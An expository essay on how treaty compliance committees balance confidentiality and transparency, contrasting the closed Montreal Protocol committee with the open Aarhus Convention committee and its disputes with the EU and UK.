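# Confidentiality and Transparency in Treaty Compliance Committees

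## What a compliance committee can open and what it can close

A compliance committee is a standing body under a treaty that examines whether the parties meet their obligations. The parties are the states that have joined the treaty and sometimes an organisation such as the European Union. The committee reads their reports, questions their officials, and then either reports its findings or decides the matter itself. It needs information that governments and companies would often rather keep confidential, while the people affected by its conclusions want to see the basis for them. It therefore needs rules on who may watch its meetings, which papers it publishes and which secrets it protects.

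The best-known compliance committees belong to environmental treaties. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (Fitzmaurice, 2024) dates the practice from 1992, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals created their committee. Similar mechanisms now exist for trade, international finance, disarmament, criminal law and cultural heritage, according to *Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts* (Voigt and Foster, 2024).

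Compliance committees are small. The one under the Basel Convention, which governs shipments of hazardous waste between countries, has fifteen members drawn from the five regional groups of the United Nations. Members represent states under most environmental treaties, though under a few they serve as independent experts. This affects confidentiality because a member who represents a government may work for a rival from which another state wants to keep its data.

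### How a committee differs from a court

A compliance committee exists to bring a state back to its obligations, and it can act even if nobody has suffered an injury. A court instead settles a dispute in which one state claims that another has broken a rule, and its judgment binds both. Often the state before a committee has not defied the treaty. Fitzmaurice points out that many failures come from a lack of money or administrative capacity.

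An injured state can seek reparation under the general law on state responsibility, but compliance procedures do not provide for it. In 2006 a ship unloaded 530 tons of toxic waste in Côte d'Ivoire, and the waste ended up at 15 or more sites around Abidjan. As Treves, Pineschi and colleagues (2009) explain in *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Côte d'Ivoire could have demanded clean-up and compensation under the general law if the exporting state had broken the Basel Convention. Compliance procedures instead lead to advice, technical help, money, warnings and, rarely, the suspension of some privilege under the treaty.

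A committee's written conclusion on whether a party complied is a finding. It comes close to a court's ruling that a state has breached the law, and Treves and colleagues admit that the two are hard to tell apart. But a finding is not *res judicata*, a final ruling that later judges may not reopen, and it usually does not bind the state. Treves and colleagues argue that a court hearing a related dispute may still take the committee's conclusions into account, after checking what standards and safeguards the committee applied. A state that speaks openly to a committee therefore has to consider who else may later learn what it said.

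### The course of a case

A case can begin when a state reports its own difficulties, another party complains, or the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, refers a problem it has noticed in national reports. Only a few treaties let members of the public start a case. Governments seldom complain about one another, so the busiest committees are those that accept cases from the secretariat or from non-governmental organisations. Negotiators argue over these trigger rules partly because a case can expose sensitive information to other states and the press.

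The next stage is gathering information. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries, the secretariat has fifteen days to pass one party's complaint to the party it concerns. That party replies, and the secretariat forwards both sides' papers to the committee. In all the procedures that Treves and colleagues compared, the state under examination may see the documents and comment on the submissions, but the complaining state often has no more rights than any other party.

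At the hearing, the state concerned and sometimes others address the committee. The members then deliberate, discussing and drafting their decision among themselves. Treaty texts do not always use the words this way. Under the Cartagena rules, both states may join the "deliberations" but not the drafting or adoption of the recommendation, so "deliberations" there means something closer to the hearing.

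The members then adopt their finding, normally by consensus. If consensus fails, the Cartagena committee can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting or by eight members, whichever is greater. Its report must then reflect the views of all the members. The state concerned can comment in writing on the recommendations, and its comments accompany the committee's report.

A compliance committee's recommendations go to the conference of the parties, the plenary meeting of all the states in the treaty, which takes the final decision under most treaties. The plenary can gradually increase pressure on a state that stays in default. Under the European convention on long-range air pollution, decisions on such states have moved from expressing "disappointment" to "concern", then to urging and later "strongly" urging them to act. Some committees can decide without a plenary vote. The committee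 under the Paris Agreement on climate change adopts its own decisions and reports to the parties once a year, but it may not impose penalties.

### Six separate choices

A compliance committee can be open in some respects and closed in others. Its rules have to settle at least six questions about openness, and the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

- Who attends the hearing? Under the Basel Convention, a meeting about one state's compliance is a closed session, which only members, officials and invited participants may attend, unless the committee and that state agree to open it. Even the state that complained may have to wait outside. The Cartagena rules give the complaining state a seat. Under several other treaties the text is silent and the committee's chair often decides case by case.
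- Who attends the deliberation? Practice is far more uniform here. The states involved leave before the committee adopts its report, and a member who represents one of them abstains. Treves and colleagues give impartiality as the reason, which would hold even in a case without a single secret document.
- Which documents does the committee release? It may publish the complaint, the reply, the minutes and the finding, or only some of them. It may also publish a document after redaction, that is, with the protected passages removed.
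- Does the finding name the state? A committee can write that "one party" missed its deadline, or it can resort to public naming and identify the party. The Paris Agreement committee may issue "findings of fact", for instance that a state has not filed a required report. Fitzmaurice notes that such a finding might take the form of a public statement, a letter to the state or an entry in the annual report, and that the rules leave the form open. A letter to one government and a statement to the world can contain the same sentence.
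- Who sees the underlying data? Members may see everything while other parties see totals and the public sees only the conclusion. Such an arrangement, in which different groups see different amounts of the same information, is tiered access. It works only if each group keeps quiet. The 2006 draft rules for the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, put a duty of confidentiality on the committee, on every party and on every person involved in the deliberations.
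- When does each item come out? A state may receive a draft finding weeks before anyone else, so that it can correct errors. Delay can also drain a disclosure of its use: a document that appears after the parties have voted cannot change the vote.

Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations. There is no standard set of rules, and governments negotiate them treaty by treaty. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas is a recent example. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) records that delegates at the preparatory session in March and April 2026 could not agree on rules of procedure for the conference of the parties. They also left the terms of reference for the treaty's subsidiary bodies to the first conference, according to IISD's *Progress Mixed as Countries Chart Course for BBNJ Agreement COP1*, and many of the disagreements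 had little to do with the ocean.

Transparency can apply to how states perform, including their emissions, shipments and late reports. It can also apply to how the committee works, including its rules, its members' conflicts of interest, how it votes and the reasons for its findings. A committee could publish every party's figures without explaining how it judged them, or publish its full reasons and every dissent with the countries' names removed. The Basel procedure describes itself as transparent but closes hearings on individual states by default, which is consistent as long as transparency does not require public hearings.

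### What the secrets are

Four kinds of secret come up repeatedly. They belong to different people, so a rule that suits one kind may do nothing to protect another.

Confidential business information is commercial data whose release would help a competitor, such as production figures or technical designs. The case for protecting it is that a company should not lose its market because its government joined a treaty, and that a company that fears this will press its government to report as little as possible. But the same figures may be the only proof of how much of a banned or dangerous substance a country makes. Some treaties specify in advance what cannot be kept confidential. Under the Stockholm Convention, on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, information on human health and safety and on the environment cannot be confidential, while parties that exchange other information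 agree between themselves how to protect it. The Rotterdam Convention lists categories of information that no party may treat as confidential. Treves and colleagues see this list as an advantage because it prevents both the committee and the state from stretching the idea of a trade secret once a case has begun.

Lists of that sort are harder to write for classified information, which a government restricts by law on national security grounds. Releasing it could expose a military weakness or show an adversary how to copy a weapon. But armed forces may well carry out the activity that a treaty limits, so a blanket exemption would give a state a place to hide a violation. The government under examination also decides what is classified. A committee that cannot check that decision can accept the state's word, look for other evidence, or draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against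 a party because it withholds evidence it could supply. An adverse inference penalizes an honest state protecting a real secret as well as a state hiding a violation.

Protecting a complainant's identity is a problem mainly where private people can bring a case or send in information. Someone who reports her own government may lose her job or face prosecution, and if she expects this she will stay silent. Yet a government can answer a complaint about a particular permit or refusal only if it knows which one, and that detail often reveals who complained. The government also has a fair interest in knowing whether its accuser has a grudge or a competing business. A committee can therefore withhold a name from the public much more easily than from the government.

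Frank diplomatic talk is the least tangible of the four. Behind closed doors, officials may admit that a ministry lost control of its licensing system, or offer a concession that they could not defend at home. In public, they would go back to prepared statements. Treves and colleagues regard confidentiality for self-reports as one way to encourage states to come forward, and they warn that trust suffers if a state has good reason to fear that others will use its admissions against it in less friendly proceedings. This argument rests on the design of the procedures and the incentives they create, not on measurements of how much more states confess in private. The other parties have an opposing interest in openness. They lose out if a committee lets a powerful state off lightly, and they cannot compare its treatment with their own if nobody records the discussion.

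### An invented case

Suppose a treaty caps each party's production of an industrial solvent at 1,000 tonnes a year. Arvenia, an imaginary party, has only one factory that makes the solvent, so its national total is also the output of one company, which keeps that figure secret from its competitors. The secretariat finds that Arvenia's report does not match its neighbours' import records and refers the matter to the committee.

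The committee meets in closed session. Arvenia's officials bring the factory's monthly production logs, concede that it exceeded the 1,000-tonne limit, and explain that the inspectorate had no staff for half the year. They leave before the members deliberate. A week later the committee publishes a two-page finding in which it names Arvenia, concludes that production exceeded the limit, gives the reasons and asks for a recovery plan by June. The logs stay secret, but any competitor who reads the finding now knows that the factory made more than 1,000 tonnes.

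A year later the committee reviews the plan, this time in an open hearing attended by journalists. Members question the officials about new inspectors and permits. When the discussion reaches the factory's current output, the chair refers to an annex that only the members and the Arvenian delegation have. The committee concludes that Arvenia is back under the cap. Although the journalists watched the whole hearing, they cannot check the output figure behind that conclusion.

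## The ozone committee: closed meetings, confidential data and public reports

The Montreal Protocol's compliance committee, formally called the Implementation Committee, works much like the imaginary one in Arvenia's first year. It meets in closed session, keeps commercial figures secret and publishes conclusions that name the state. Under the 1987 treaty, governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Each party reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty's secretariat in Nairobi compiles the reports and calculates each party's consumption, which means production plus imports minus exports. Parties that exceed a limit or fail to report come before the committee.

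The committee first met in December 1990 under interim rules, and the parties adopted the full procedure in 1992. Ten states hold seats, two from each of five regional groups, and each chooses a person to represent it. The members in 2026 include Kenya, Lebanon, Norway and Saudi Arabia, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). A dispute about the Eastern European nomination to the committee delayed the close of the parties' annual meeting in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat noted that the parties then scheduled an extraordinary meeting for July 2026 to settle the membership.

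### Three levels of access

Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the procedure set out who may see which information. The current text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) and matches the 1992 version in its *Annex IV* on these points.

- The committee's members and any party involved in its deliberations may receive information in confidence, and they must protect it.
- Any party may ask the secretariat for all the information that the committee exchanged in connection with a recommendation. If some of it is confidential, that party must keep it so.
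- Anyone at all may ask for the committee's report, which must not contain anything that the committee received in confidence.

Other parties have a broad right to see the committee's papers. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996), the best account of the committee's early years, draws on the committee's reports and on interviews with the officials who built it. Victor reads paragraph 16 as covering confidential data too, so a government whose companies compete with those of the state under examination could ask for that state's figures. The procedure sets no penalty for a party that then leaks them. But the right covers only information related to a recommendation, so if the committee discusses a case and recommends nothing, paragraph 16 gives other parties no claim to the papers.

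Parties receive the report at least six weeks before their annual meeting, so they have time to read it before deciding on the recommendations. There is no equivalent deadline for releasing the report to the public.

### Who may attend

The procedure has no rule on whether the committee's meetings are open to the public. Victor points out that the rules expressly admit only the members, the secretariat and parties involved in a submission. The committee invites others as it sees fit.

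| Who | On what footing |
|---|---|
| The ten member states | They examine the case, then draft and adopt the recommendation. A member involved in the case takes no part in the drafting or adoption. |
| A party that complains about another, or the party it complains about | It has a right to take part while the committee considers the complaint, but not in the drafting. |
| A party whose case began in another way | It comes when the committee invites it, as North Korea did in 2025. |
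| The secretariat | It organises the meetings and presents the state of the data. |
| The Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and the agencies that carry them out | They have come by invitation since 1992. |
| The Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects in former communist countries | It began attending in 1995, when five of those countries came before the committee. |
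| States outside the treaty | Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan came once, because Russia's case was likely to affect them. |
| Non-governmental organisations | The rules make no provision for them. |

In June 1995 an environmental group asked informally to attend, the first request of its kind, and was refused. According to Victor, whose account relies on background interviews, the reasons were that confidential, delicate or sensitive information might come up and that an outsider's presence could make the discussion less frank.

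Protecting commercial data did not require closing the whole meeting, because the chair could have sent observers out only while the committee discussed the figures. Most of the committee's work up to then had also concerned reports that states had failed to send, so there were no figures to leak. Frankness is a reason to close the whole meeting, because nobody knows in advance when an official will admit something awkward. But the meetings were never limited to diplomats from the states concerned. The Ozone Secretariat recorded that eight of the committee's ten members attended the December 2000 meeting, along with the World Bank, three United Nations agencies and the secretariat of the Multilateral Fund. Paragraph 15 does not mention such guests among those who must protect confidential information.

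The committee's procedure has only 16 paragraphs, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024) explains that the committee relies "to a considerable extent on custom and precedent", which will continue to evolve. The exclusion of observers is one such custom. Since the text does not require it, the committee could probably relax it without asking the parties to amend the procedure.

### How the secretariat protects production figures

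The rules on data are older than the committee. At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties adopted *Decision I/11*, which still governs how the Ozone Secretariat treats the data they report. The decision has five steps.

1. Each party reports its annual production, imports and exports of every controlled chemical separately.
2. A party that considers some of its data confidential asks for a guarantee when it sends them. The secretariat must treat the data with professional secrecy, which means that its staff may work with them but not disclose them.
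3. In its reports the secretariat adds together the data of several parties, so that readers cannot recover a confidential figure. It also publishes the total over all parties for each chemical.
4. Another party may see the confidential data if it first promises in writing to keep them secret and not to publish them in any way.
5. If parties take a disagreement to formal dispute settlement, the secretariat makes the data available there, again in confidence.

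The reporting party alone decides what counts as confidential, with no list of exceptions like the Rotterdam Convention's. According to Victor, nearly all governments marked as confidential almost all their production data on the main CFCs and on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The secretariat responded by treating every production and trade figure as confidential. It published each country's production and consumption for whole groups of chemicals but withheld the figures for individual chemicals.

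An invented example shows what a total can hide. Three countries make a chemical: A produces 600 tonnes, B 300 and C 100. The secretariat publishes the total of 1,000. A reader who knows nothing else cannot tell how it divides. Country A, though, can subtract its own 600 and learn that B and C together made 400. If A then finds B's 300 in a company's annual accounts, it can work out C's output exactly:

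1,000 − 600 − 300 = 100.

Anyone who knows the total and all but one of the producers' figures can calculate the remaining figure. If there are two producers, each can subtract its own output from the total to find the other's. If there is only one, the published total is that producer's figure. The third step of the decision then contradicts itself, because it requires the secretariat to publish the total for each chemical and keep the producer's figure from readers. A phase-out makes a single producer more likely, because the number of producers falls as countries stop making the chemical.

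The group figures can also reveal confidential data when combined with other published totals. The secretariat calculates each group figure by multiplying the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the harm one tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and adding the results. Suppose country C makes chemical X, with a potential of 1, and chemical Y, with a potential of 0.5, and its published group figure is 150. If C is the only producer of X and the published world total for X is 100 tonnes, X accounts for 100 of the 150. Y accounts for the other 50, so C must have made 100 tonnes of Y.

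Victor could not tell whether governments believed the exchange of confidential data was secure, and nothing had tested its security by the time he wrote. He found few problems with confidential data in practice, and missing data were a far bigger problem. The European Community did have trouble compiling its consumption data, partly because it wanted to protect business secrets, and a 1990 amendment allowed it to report only its trade with countries outside the Community.

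The committee still uses decision I/11 to get evidence it might otherwise not receive. In 2025 Somalia asked to revise its baseline for hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced older refrigerants. Later cuts are calculated from the baseline, so a higher one lets a country use more. The committee found Somalia's evidence insufficient. It added that Somalia could send the missing information under decision I/11 if it was confidential, as the Ozone Secretariat's public list of recommendations shows.

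### A closed committee that names states

The committee meets in private but names states publicly. From its third meeting, in April 1992, it named the parties that had failed to submit baseline data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002) has separate entries for 19 parties, including Russia, India, Israel and the European Community.

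At its 75th meeting, in 2025, the committee adopted 17 recommendations, and the public list still names the parties concerned in each one. Six appear under the heading of non-compliance, and they concern North Korea, Israel, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia and Mali. Israel had reported its own non-compliance. The committee published Israel's 2024 consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), another group of refrigerants, as 4.33 tonnes against a limit of 1.6, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. It asked Israel for a plan of action by the end of March 2026.

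North Korea's case at the previous meeting shows how much detail from a closed session can become public. The country had promised to produce no more than 24.80 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2021 and to consume no more than 58.00. It reported 24.81 and 58.03. The committee noted "with serious concern" that North Korea had not explained these tiny excesses, and recorded further excesses for 2023 and 2024. It also reminded the government that the other parties might cut off its supply of the chemicals. A North Korean representative attended and gave the members information, but the recommendation published by the Ozone Secretariat does not include it.

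Outsiders learn from the committee's public reports which state broke which limit, by how much, and what it must do next, but they cannot watch the questioning. Each published figure is a total for a group of chemicals, so the committee can release it without revealing the output of any single product.

Victor followed up 16 cases in which the committee had summoned states to its closed meetings for persistently failing to report data. The committee sent nine invitations in 1993 and seven in 1994, to 14 states in all, since Iran and Syria were invited in both years. In eight cases the state brought at least some data to the meeting or sent them shortly before. In four cases the states, Trinidad and Tobago, Togo, Lebanon and Swaziland, neither came nor sent the data. In the remaining four the state came and explained its difficulties, and two of these states offered a timetable.

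Half of the cases produced data, which is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the meeting contributed because there was no comparison group of delinquent states that the committee left alone. Victor thinks the invitation acted as a deadline and probably sped up reporting. Many developing countries were also receiving money from the Multilateral Fund to collect their data, and he considers that money more influential than the committee. The cases also don't isolate the effect of privacy, since the committee was naming delinquent states in its reports at the same time.

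The committee got its clearest result in 1995 by threatening Mauritania's access to the Fund. It recommended that Mauritania lose its status as a developing country under the treaty, and with it that access, because its baseline data were still missing. The data arrived within days. But late annual reports remained common, and in 1995 about half of the parties had still not sent their data for 1993.

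### The CFC-11 emissions

All these cases concerned missing reports or excesses that governments had reported themselves. In 2018 a different problem arose for the committee's system. Someone was emitting CFC-11, a banned chemical that did not appear in the reports. CFC-11 had been common in insulating foam, and the parties had agreed to end its production for almost all uses by 2010.

In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 25 percent, give or take 13, since 2012, and pointed to East Asia as the source (Battesti 2018). In July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, alleged that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make polyurethane foam. In August, the spokesperson of the Chinese embassy in London replied in an open letter to the *Guardian* that China had investigated and would continue to crack down on illegal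 production and use.

The committee was poorly placed to find such a violation by itself. It relies mainly on what governments report and what the secretariat passes on, and a government cannot report illegal production that it has not discovered. If a government knows but keeps quiet, the committee has little evidence to contradict it. Its rules allow it to gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It can consider other information about compliance that someone has found and that reaches it through the secretariat.

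An environmental observer at the committee's meetings would have had the same incomplete reports as everyone else, so it is difficult to blame the closed meetings for the delay. Outsiders can, however, check the published totals. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can compare world emissions with the world production that governments have declared. A mismatch suggests that somebody is breaking the rules. Scientists need measuring stations near the source to locate it, and someone has to visit the factories to find out who is responsible.

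The parties responded in November 2018 by deciding that all of them would share any data they had on illegal production and use of CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency praised the speed of the response but called for lasting changes to the system. In 2022 the parties took up the gaps in the global network for monitoring controlled chemicals in the air, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025). By August 2026 the Ozone Secretariat was examining possible sites for stations to measure regional emissions. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties are also due to consider two proposals against illegal trade, one from the African states and one from Canada, the European Union and others. Both would strengthen import and export licensing and data reporting.

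These measures would give the committee more outside evidence. The rules on who may read its papers have not changed since 1992.

### Frank talk and unchecked figures

The best evidence for closed meetings is that states reported their own problems. Up to 1995, the committee learned of every problem with the limits on chemicals from the state concerned. Poland warned that it would run short of CFCs, and Russia predicted that it would miss the deadline for halons. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine declared that they could not meet their obligations.

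These states had reasons to speak besides privacy, though. For Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, money from the Global Environment Facility depended on the committee approving their plans. Russia also held a seat on the committee, and Victor doubts that it would have discussed its problems there otherwise. Israel also reported itself in 2025 under a procedure that was bound to make its name and its excess public, so at least in that case publicity of the result did not prevent a self-report. The committee has held no open hearings, so its history cannot show whether one would have prevented the report.

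Some of the frankness may have depended on the committee's silence about unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund. By 1995 the parties owed the fund 119 million dollars, about 22 percent of the agreed contributions, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of that debt. Victor suggests that scrutiny of their debts might have discouraged these countries from volunteering their other failures. Avoiding the subject may have been sensible, but no outsiders were present to object.

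The charge that nobody checked the figures is well founded for the early years. Up to 1995, neither the secretariat nor any party had formally questioned the truth of reported data, and the committee had not used its power to verify any. The secretariat did look for implausible numbers and raised them privately with the government concerned. In 1995 Kuwait and Lebanon exceeded the consumption limit for treatment as developing countries. Kuwait attributed its halon figure to a typing error and Lebanon disputed the population estimate, and with the corrected numbers both fell below the limit. Both explanations may have been true. The committee advised the secretariat to use the data Lebanon supplied, even where they conflicted with United Nations statistics. Some members had already argued for rules to stop governments from adjusting their data to keep developing-country status.

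The committee has since become stricter about such revisions. A party that wants to change its baseline must now supply specified evidence, and at the 75th meeting the committee held back requests from Armenia and Somalia because their evidence was insufficient. It offered Armenia the alternative of including the baseline years in a verification of its consumption. Confidential treatment makes these checks easier because a government can hand over company records without publishing them. But a false annual figure that no government asks to revise can still pass unless the secretariat, another party or an outside scientist notices it. Since 1989, governments have had the right to see one another's confidential data in return for a written promise, but in the years that Victor studied, none formally challenged a figure.

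## The Aarhus committee: open hearings and published findings

The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention works in public by default, whereas the ozone committee meets in closed session. Governments adopted the convention in the Danish city of Aarhus in 1998, under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It gives the public the right to obtain environmental information from authorities, take part in environmental decisions, and go to court over them. Its 48 parties cover most of Europe and Central Asia and include the European Union.

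The Aarhus committee judges whether governments share information with the public, which it could hardly do in private. In its first years it had to decide what "participation" in its own proceedings meant, and it took the meaning from the convention. UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005) records that participants have the right to comment, to be heard and to have the committee take their comments into account. Openness was also a practical necessity, because members of the public can bring cases and cannot argue them without access to the file.

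Governments also risk less from openness here than they would under the ozone treaty. The first cases concerned a power line through a residential area, a canal in the Danube delta and a law on building expressways. For such cases, the committee mostly needs laws, permits and court decisions, and seldom a company's production figures. Its members also serve as individuals rather than as representatives of possibly rival governments, and environmental organisations may nominate candidates.

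### The confidentiality rules of 2002

The parties created the committee at their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002. Their decision I/7, reproduced in UNECE's *Review of Compliance* (2004), covers confidentiality in paragraphs 26 to 31 of its annex. Under paragraph 26, "no information held by the Committee shall be kept confidential", subject to three exceptions in the paragraphs that follow.

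| Information | What makes it confidential | May other parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the convention lets national authorities withhold (paragraph 27) | It falls under one of the convention's exceptions, and the sender gave it in confidence | Yes, on request, if it relates to a recommendation and they keep it secret |
| A party's information about its own failure to comply (paragraph 28) | The party gave it in confidence when it reported itself | Yes, on the same terms |
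| Information from a person who fears reprisals (paragraph 29) | The person asks for confidentiality for that reason | No |

The first exception uses the grounds in article 4 of the convention on which a national authority may refuse a request for information. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) lists among them internal communications, national defence, public security, international relations, commercial secrets and intellectual property. An authority must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. Article 4 does not let companies keep emissions data secret on commercial grounds if the data matter for protecting the environment. On a plain reading, a government could not ask the committee to keep such data secret on those grounds either. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the reporting government alone decides what is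 confidential.

Under paragraph 30, the committee closes a meeting when this is necessary to protect information under one of the three exceptions. An official's wish to speak frankly is not enough, although a party that reports itself can ask for confidentiality under paragraph 28.

Paragraph 31 keeps confidential information out of the committee's reports, but it gives other parties nearly the same access to that information as the ozone procedure does. This makes the exception for national defence weaker than it looks. For example, a government might send the committee a classified map of a military site to explain why it refused to release a pollution study. The public would not see the map, but if the committee made a recommendation in the case, every other party could ask for the map. A government with a serious military secret would probably send a summary or nothing.

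### Complainants who fear reprisals

Only the third exception keeps information from governments, including the one under examination. The person must fear being "penalized, persecuted or harassed", but decision I/7 does not require proof of the danger. By 2005 the committee had extended the protection to complainants who feared for somebody else, such as a colleague or a source. The committee itself must still know who is complaining, because it may not consider anonymous "communications", the convention's term for complaints from the public.

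This protection can make a case hard to handle, because the committee has to forward the complaint to the government and give it a chance to reply. If a villager complains that her mayor refused to show her the permit file for a quarry, and she was the only person who asked for it, any useful description of the refusal identifies her. The committee could describe the mayor's practice in general terms, which might leave the government unable to answer, or it could ask her permission to forward the details. Decision I/7 does not allow the committee to show the details to a few officials in return for a promise of secrecy.

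Someone outside the country can sometimes complain instead. In May 2004 Biotica, an organisation in Moldova, complained about Turkmenistan's new law on public associations. The Turkmen authorities had no power over Biotica, whereas a Turkmen group would have been challenging the law that governed its own activities. The committee accepted the complaint and found that Turkmenistan had not complied with the convention. The government had also ignored a letter about the law from the secretariat, according to UNECE's *Report on the Fifth Meeting* (2004). This route works best when the evidence is a published law, because an outsider would find it much harder to prove, for example, that the police had threatened a particular villager.

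Keeping a name secret does little to protect people who already oppose a project publicly. In 2021 the parties created a special rapporteur on environmental defenders, who can write to governments or publicise a case when somebody faces reprisals. According to the legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the parties acted after increasingly worrying reports to the committee. The two scholars mention the 2019 murder of two Romanian forest rangers who were responding to illegal logging. The rapporteur also keeps information confidential unless the complainant agrees to release it, but he warns complainants that hiding the victim's identity may limit what he can do. His form therefore asks for consent to disclose it, unless disclosure would put the victim at serious risk.

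### One complaint from filing to publication

One of the committee's first cases came from Green Salvation, an environmental group in Kazakhstan. The group had asked Kazatomprom, the national nuclear authority, for information on the import and disposal of radioactive waste. On 7 February 2004 it complained to the committee about how the government had handled the request.

After a preliminary check that the complaint was admissible, the committee sent it to the government, which had until 17 October 2004 to reply. In September, while the case was pending, the committee decided to post admissible complaints on its website once it had forwarded them to the governments concerned. A notice would state that posting a complaint did not mean the committee endorsed it. Inadmissible complaints would not be posted, but anyone could ask the secretariat for a copy.

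The committee took up the case in open session in December 2004. Under its procedures the complainant and the government each present their case, and the members question them. Observers may comment if the chair invites them. The complainant then makes final comments, and the government speaks last. Everyone except the members and the secretariat leaves before the committee drafts its findings. In this case the members began drafting in closed session and continued by e-mail.

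Green Salvation and the government then received the draft and could comment on it. The committee adopted its final findings in February 2005, about a year after the complaint arrived, and concluded that Kazakhstan had not complied. It published the findings as an addendum to its meeting report and recommended that the parties endorse them in Almaty that May. Readers can also learn from such findings how the committee handled a case. In a later case about a Lithuanian landfill, UNECE (2008) recorded when the committee declared the complaint admissible, when it forwarded the complaint and when the complainant answered the committee's questions.

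The committee now has many more cases. Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* reports that it had received 210 complaints from the public by October 2024. The committee meets four times a year, partly in public, and puts its case files online. To save time, it can start deliberating without a hearing. In those cases outsiders can still follow the written arguments, but they do not see officials answer questions.

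### How often governments complied

The best evidence on results comes from *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (Samvel 2020), which examined what governments did after the committee's rulings from 2004 to 2012 on access to justice, the right to challenge environmental decisions in court. Governments complied at least partly in fewer than 41 percent of the cases and made no recorded progress in 59 percent.

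That is a poor record for a committee with such open procedures, but many of the required changes were difficult. Governments had to let environmental groups challenge permits, reduce the cost of going to court or make courts act before construction began, which often requires new legislation. The ozone committee asked many governments to send in a late data report, which is easier, so the two committees' results are hard to compare.

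Samvel relied on the recommendations and progress assessments that the parties had adopted at their meetings, which could be generous. When Germany changed its law on legal challenges by environmental groups, the committee accepted the change without asking for evidence of how German courts applied it. But the study came out in April 2020, too early to count reforms that took longer.

The study does not show whether openness helped, because it does not compare these cases with similar ones that a committee handled in private. Samvel concludes that governments usually decided whether to comply based on how well a ruling suited conditions at home, and that the committee's design and the legal force of its rulings had only a secondary influence. If that is right, a government that sees a reform as expensive or politically dangerous is unlikely to adopt it just because the finding is public.

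### The EU's resistance

The EU's first major dispute with the committee began with a 2008 complaint about access to EU courts. In June 2016 the committee adopted draft findings that neither EU legislation nor the case law of the EU's Court of Justice met the convention's requirements. By October the draft's main conclusion was public, quoted in ClientEarth's *The EU in violation of the access to justice provisions* (2016), a briefing from an environmental law organisation. The EU asked the other parties for special treatment because of its unusual legal character, and they refused.

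In 2021 the EU amended the regulation that applies the convention to its own institutions. According to the Council of the EU (2021), the parties endorsed the findings at their meeting that year and concluded that the EU had taken the necessary steps. The case had taken 13 years. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg cite it as an example of the committee coaxing a party into compliance through dialogue. It is also an example of a party changing its law after resisting a public finding, though the outcome does not show how much the publicity contributed.

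A second case concerned state aid, the subsidies that EU governments may grant only with the European Commission's approval. The committee found that the public had no adequate way to challenge these approvals and called on the EU to change its law. At the EU's request, the parties postponed their decision on whether to endorse this finding from 2021 to 2025. The committee had already published the finding, but endorsement would give it more legal weight, because an endorsed finding can count as the parties' agreed interpretation of the convention. Samvel describes a long-standing view that the committee's rulings are non-binding, so Schneider and Andrusevych go too far when they call endorsed findings legally binding beyond dispute.

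The parties met again in Geneva in November 2025, and this time the main dispute concerned the United Kingdom. In October the committee had adopted findings on the UK's Withdrawal Bill, part of its departure from the EU. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that findings on the UK that year criticised its failure to ensure that the public was routinely consulted on draft environmental legislation.

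Accounts differ on what the governments wanted. In the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU and its member states proposed to defer recent findings to an extraordinary meeting in 2026, because they had not had time to assess such long and complex documents. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg instead describe a British attempt, with EU support, to put off discussion of the committee's findings until 2029.

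The complaint about time had some basis. Under the 2002 rules, the committee must finish each report to the parties at least twelve weeks before they meet, but it adopted the UK findings less than seven weeks before this meeting. The committee's members replied that it had met every deadline and that the parties had followed the same timetable at their previous six meetings. "We have played by your rules," its chair, Áine Ryall, told them. Eleanor Sharpston, another member, argued that the parties could change the rules for future meetings but not for findings already in front of them.

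In the end the parties postponed only the decision on the UK. They endorsed the other findings, including the one on state aid. The UK reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations in the decisions the parties adopted.

The EU and the committee also clashed over the committee's membership. The Commission nominated one of its own lawyers, although serving government officials had not previously sat on the committee. Langrand (2025) reported in *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* that Norway and Switzerland objected and that Ryall threatened to resign if the parties elected the nominee. The Commission accepted a compromise candidate. The EU's member states held 27 of the 48 votes, but the parties almost always decide by consensus, which gave smaller states room to resist.

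### Does publicity make governments more stubborn?

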